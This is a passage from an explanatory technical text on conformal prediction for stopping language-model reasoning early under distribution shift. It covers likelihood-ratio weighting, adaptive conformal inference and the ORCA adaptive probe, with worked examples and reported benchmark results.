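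Reweighting is more promising when only the shares of a few known topics change. If the questions within each topic have the same distribution as before, the likelihood ratio depends only on the topic. The tutoring service in the earlier example could give arithmetic questions a weight of 40/60, algebra questions a weight of 1 and geometry questions a weight of 3. These weights would be wrong if the geometry questions had also become harder.

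The weighted method's guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies the stricter guarantee for the particular calibration set being used. It compares three ways to obtain this guarantee: running the weighted method at a stricter level, a weighted form of Learn then Test, and rejection sampling. Each gives the smallest valid sets in some circumstances.

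Rejection sampling is the easiest of these to apply to a stopping rule. The operator keeps each calibration question with probability w(x)/B, where B is the largest possible weight. The remaining questions follow the new distribution exactly, so the ordinary binomial test is valid. In the example where half of the new questions are hard, B is 2.5, so the operator keeps all 40 hard questions and about 40 of the 160 easy ones. With α = 10% and δ = 5%, a setting may lose at most 3 of these 80 questions, compared with 12 of the original 200.

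A small group with a large weight can make some bounds very wasteful. In one example from the 2026 paper, the weight is about 21 for one group and 0.99 for everything else, so the group grows from roughly 0.05% of questions to 1%. By the rule of thumb for effective sample size, this reweighting loses only about a sixth of the sample. But any bound that scales with the largest weight is as wide as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller.

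Weights can also correct for a known change in how the model generates its answers. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* uses them to estimate the risk of a restricted version of a model from the original model's responses. That method still assumes that the calibration prompts and the new prompt are exchangeable.

### Fixed weights for gradual change

If questions change gradually, an operator can give recent calibration questions more weight without estimating any likelihood ratio. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* shows how much coverage this can lose. The user chooses weights w_i between 0 and 1 before seeing the data, and the new question gets a weight of 1. Coverage is then at least

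1 − α − Σ w_i d_i / (1 + Σ w_i),

where d_i is the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole sequence of questions and its distribution after question i and the new one swap places. For independent questions, d_i is at most twice the distance between the distributions of those two questions.

Suppose an operator has 1,000 calibration questions in order of arrival, and the distribution moves by at most 0.01 percentage points with each new question. With equal weights, the bound allows coverage to fall 10 points below the target. If each question instead gets 0.99 times the weight of the next newer one, the bound allows a shortfall of only about 2 points, but the effective sample size falls from 1,000 to about 200.

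When nothing has changed, every d_i is zero and any fixed weights keep the full guarantee, whereas incorrectly estimated likelihood ratios can still lose coverage. After a change, fixed weights don't restore the full guarantee, and the operator rarely knows the distances that limit the shortfall. On Australian electricity data, the method kept coverage close to its 90% target over a long period in which ordinary conformal prediction fell far below it. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) builds on the same bound for risk control.

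*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors* (Ulmer, Zerva and Martins, 2024) applies the weighted threshold to text generation. Before the model chooses each token, the method finds the 100 stored calibration steps whose hidden states are closest to the current one. It gives closer steps more weight and uses the weighted threshold to decide which tokens the model may choose from.

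On German-to-English translation with a 90% coverage target, the nearest-neighbour sets contained the correct token 83% to 84% of the time with a 400-million-parameter model and 89% of the time with a 1.2-billion-parameter model. These sets included 16% to 25% of the vocabulary. An earlier conformal method produced sets that contained the correct token over 99% of the time, but they included at least 94% of the vocabulary.

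The proof doesn't cover this method, because the weights depend on the data. Ulmer and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on their experiments instead. The same limitation would apply to a stopping rule that weighted calibration questions by their similarity to the new question.

### Correcting the error rate over time

If an operator learns after each question whether the rule made an error, a much simpler correction is available. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error target with an adjustable one, α_t, for question t. If err_t is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, the update is

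α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

With α = 10% and their step size of γ = 0.005, each error lowers the adjustable target by 0.45 percentage points and each success raises it by 0.05 points, so nine successes cancel one error. If errors become more common, the procedure becomes more conservative.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T questions,

α_{T+1} − α_1 = γ(Tα − total errors).

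The adjustable target can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. Once it falls below 0, the method returns every possible answer, so there are no errors and the target rises again. Once it rises above 1, the method returns no answers, so every question is an error and the target falls. Rearranging the equation shows that the average error rate differs from α by at most

(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT).

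This limit holds for any sequence of questions, even one an adversary chose. With α_1 = 10% and γ = 0.005, it is 18 percentage points after 1,000 questions and 1.8 after 10,000. A larger step size tightens the limit and lets the threshold react faster, but makes it less stable.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on share-price volatility. The ordinary method failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae, a US mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed close to its 90% target over two-year windows.

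The guarantee covers only the average error rate over time. A procedure that returned every possible answer on 90% of questions and no answer on the other 10% would have a 10% error rate. As in conformal risk control, the guarantee also requires that the most cautious setting make no errors, which capped sampling can't ensure.

The need for feedback is a bigger obstacle for early stopping, because each update requires an audit, which cancels the saving on that question. Auditing only a random 1% of requests would preserve most of the saving but slow the correction. A million requests would provide 10,000 updates, enough to lower the limit for the audited questions to 1.8 points.

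### Probes that adapt during one chain of reasoning

ORCA, the method that Zhou and colleagues introduce in *Online Reasoning Calibration*, needs no feedback after deployment. It adapts a probe on the model's hidden states while the model works on a single question. At each step it does the following:

1. Compute the probe's score s, between 0 and 1, from the current hidden state.
2. Stop if the score has reached the calibrated threshold.
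3. Otherwise, treat the current answer as wrong and adjust the probe's weights to reduce s², its squared error if the correct score were 0.

The adjustment lowers the score of later hidden states that resemble the current one. Suppose a linear probe with a step size of 0.01 gives a score of 0.6 to a hidden state whose squared entries sum to 100. An identical state at the next step would score about 0.53, while the score of a state with nothing in common with it would barely change. The probe therefore responds to a change in the reasoning, which may mean that the model has found the answer. Training chooses starting weights that, after these adjustments, make the scores low before the first right answer and high afterwards. The probe returns to the starting weights for each new question.

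On held-out problems from the same collection as the calibration set, ORCA saved 47.5% of reasoning steps at a 10% risk target, compared with 38.0% for the static probe of Wu and colleagues. When the probes instead learned to predict agreement with the final answer, ORCA saved 40.7% and the static probe saved 34.5%. ORCA's test error at the 47.5% saving was 11.0%, slightly above the 10% target, and averaged 11.2% over ten repeats with newly trained probes.

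It is unclear how much of the gain comes from adapting during the chain, because Zhou and colleagues don't report a test of ORCA's trained starting weights with the adjustments switched off. The same linear probe, trained in the ordinary way without adaptation, saved only 23.9%. But changing the step size by a factor of a hundred barely affected ORCA's saving, which may mean that the starting weights matter more than the adjustments.

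They then applied the probes to other benchmarks without recalibrating. For probes trained to recognise correct answers, the table gives the share of steps saved and the actual error rate when the target error rate was 10%. The second version of ORCA first compresses the hidden state to 128 numbers.

| Benchmark | Static probe: saved, error | ORCA, simple: saved, error | ORCA, compressed: saved, error |
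|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 24.8%, 0.8% | 63.7%, 2.3% | 67.0%, 2.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 64.3%, 27.0% | 71.5%, 30.0% | 66.5%, 21.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8%, 5.0% | 29.3%, 15.0% | 29.5%, 10.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 13.9%, 0.0% | 26.5%, 5.6% | 25.8%, 0.0% |
| AIME 2026 | 14.7%, 5.0% | 19.8%, 5.0% | 13.4%, 5.0% |

ORCA performed impressively on MATH-500, saving more than twice as much as the static probe while keeping its error rate far below the target. On GPQA-Diamond, every probe failed. Across both kinds of training label, ORCA's error there ranged from 21% to 33%. The savings were also among the highest in the table, so once again a large saving did not show that the rule was working. The AIME results are too imprecise to support firm conclusions, because one problem changes the error rate by about five percentage points.

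These error rates, like those from the tests on the original collection, exclude questions that the model never solved. If such questions made up 30% of the total, an error rate of 21% to 33% on the rest would mean that 45% to 53% of all returned answers were wrong.

The proof for ORCA treats the whole procedure, including the adjustments to the probe, as one stopping rule and certifies it with Learn then Test. Because the probe starts afresh on every question, the adjustments don't make the losses on different questions depend on each other. But the proof assumes that the calibration and test questions are independent draws from one distribution, so the guarantee doesn't cover the experimental savings and errors on other benchmarks, including ORCA's success on MATH-500.

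The same condition applies to the source of the reasoning. In these experiments, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning chains and Qwen2.5-32B supplied only the hidden states. Zhou and colleagues advise recalibrating, or correcting with weights, whenever the deployed procedure changes, so a service in which Qwen2.5-32B wrote its own reasoning would need a new calibration set. In their tests on the original collection, at a 10% target, the saving was 12.5% with 50 calibration questions and 39.6% with 100.
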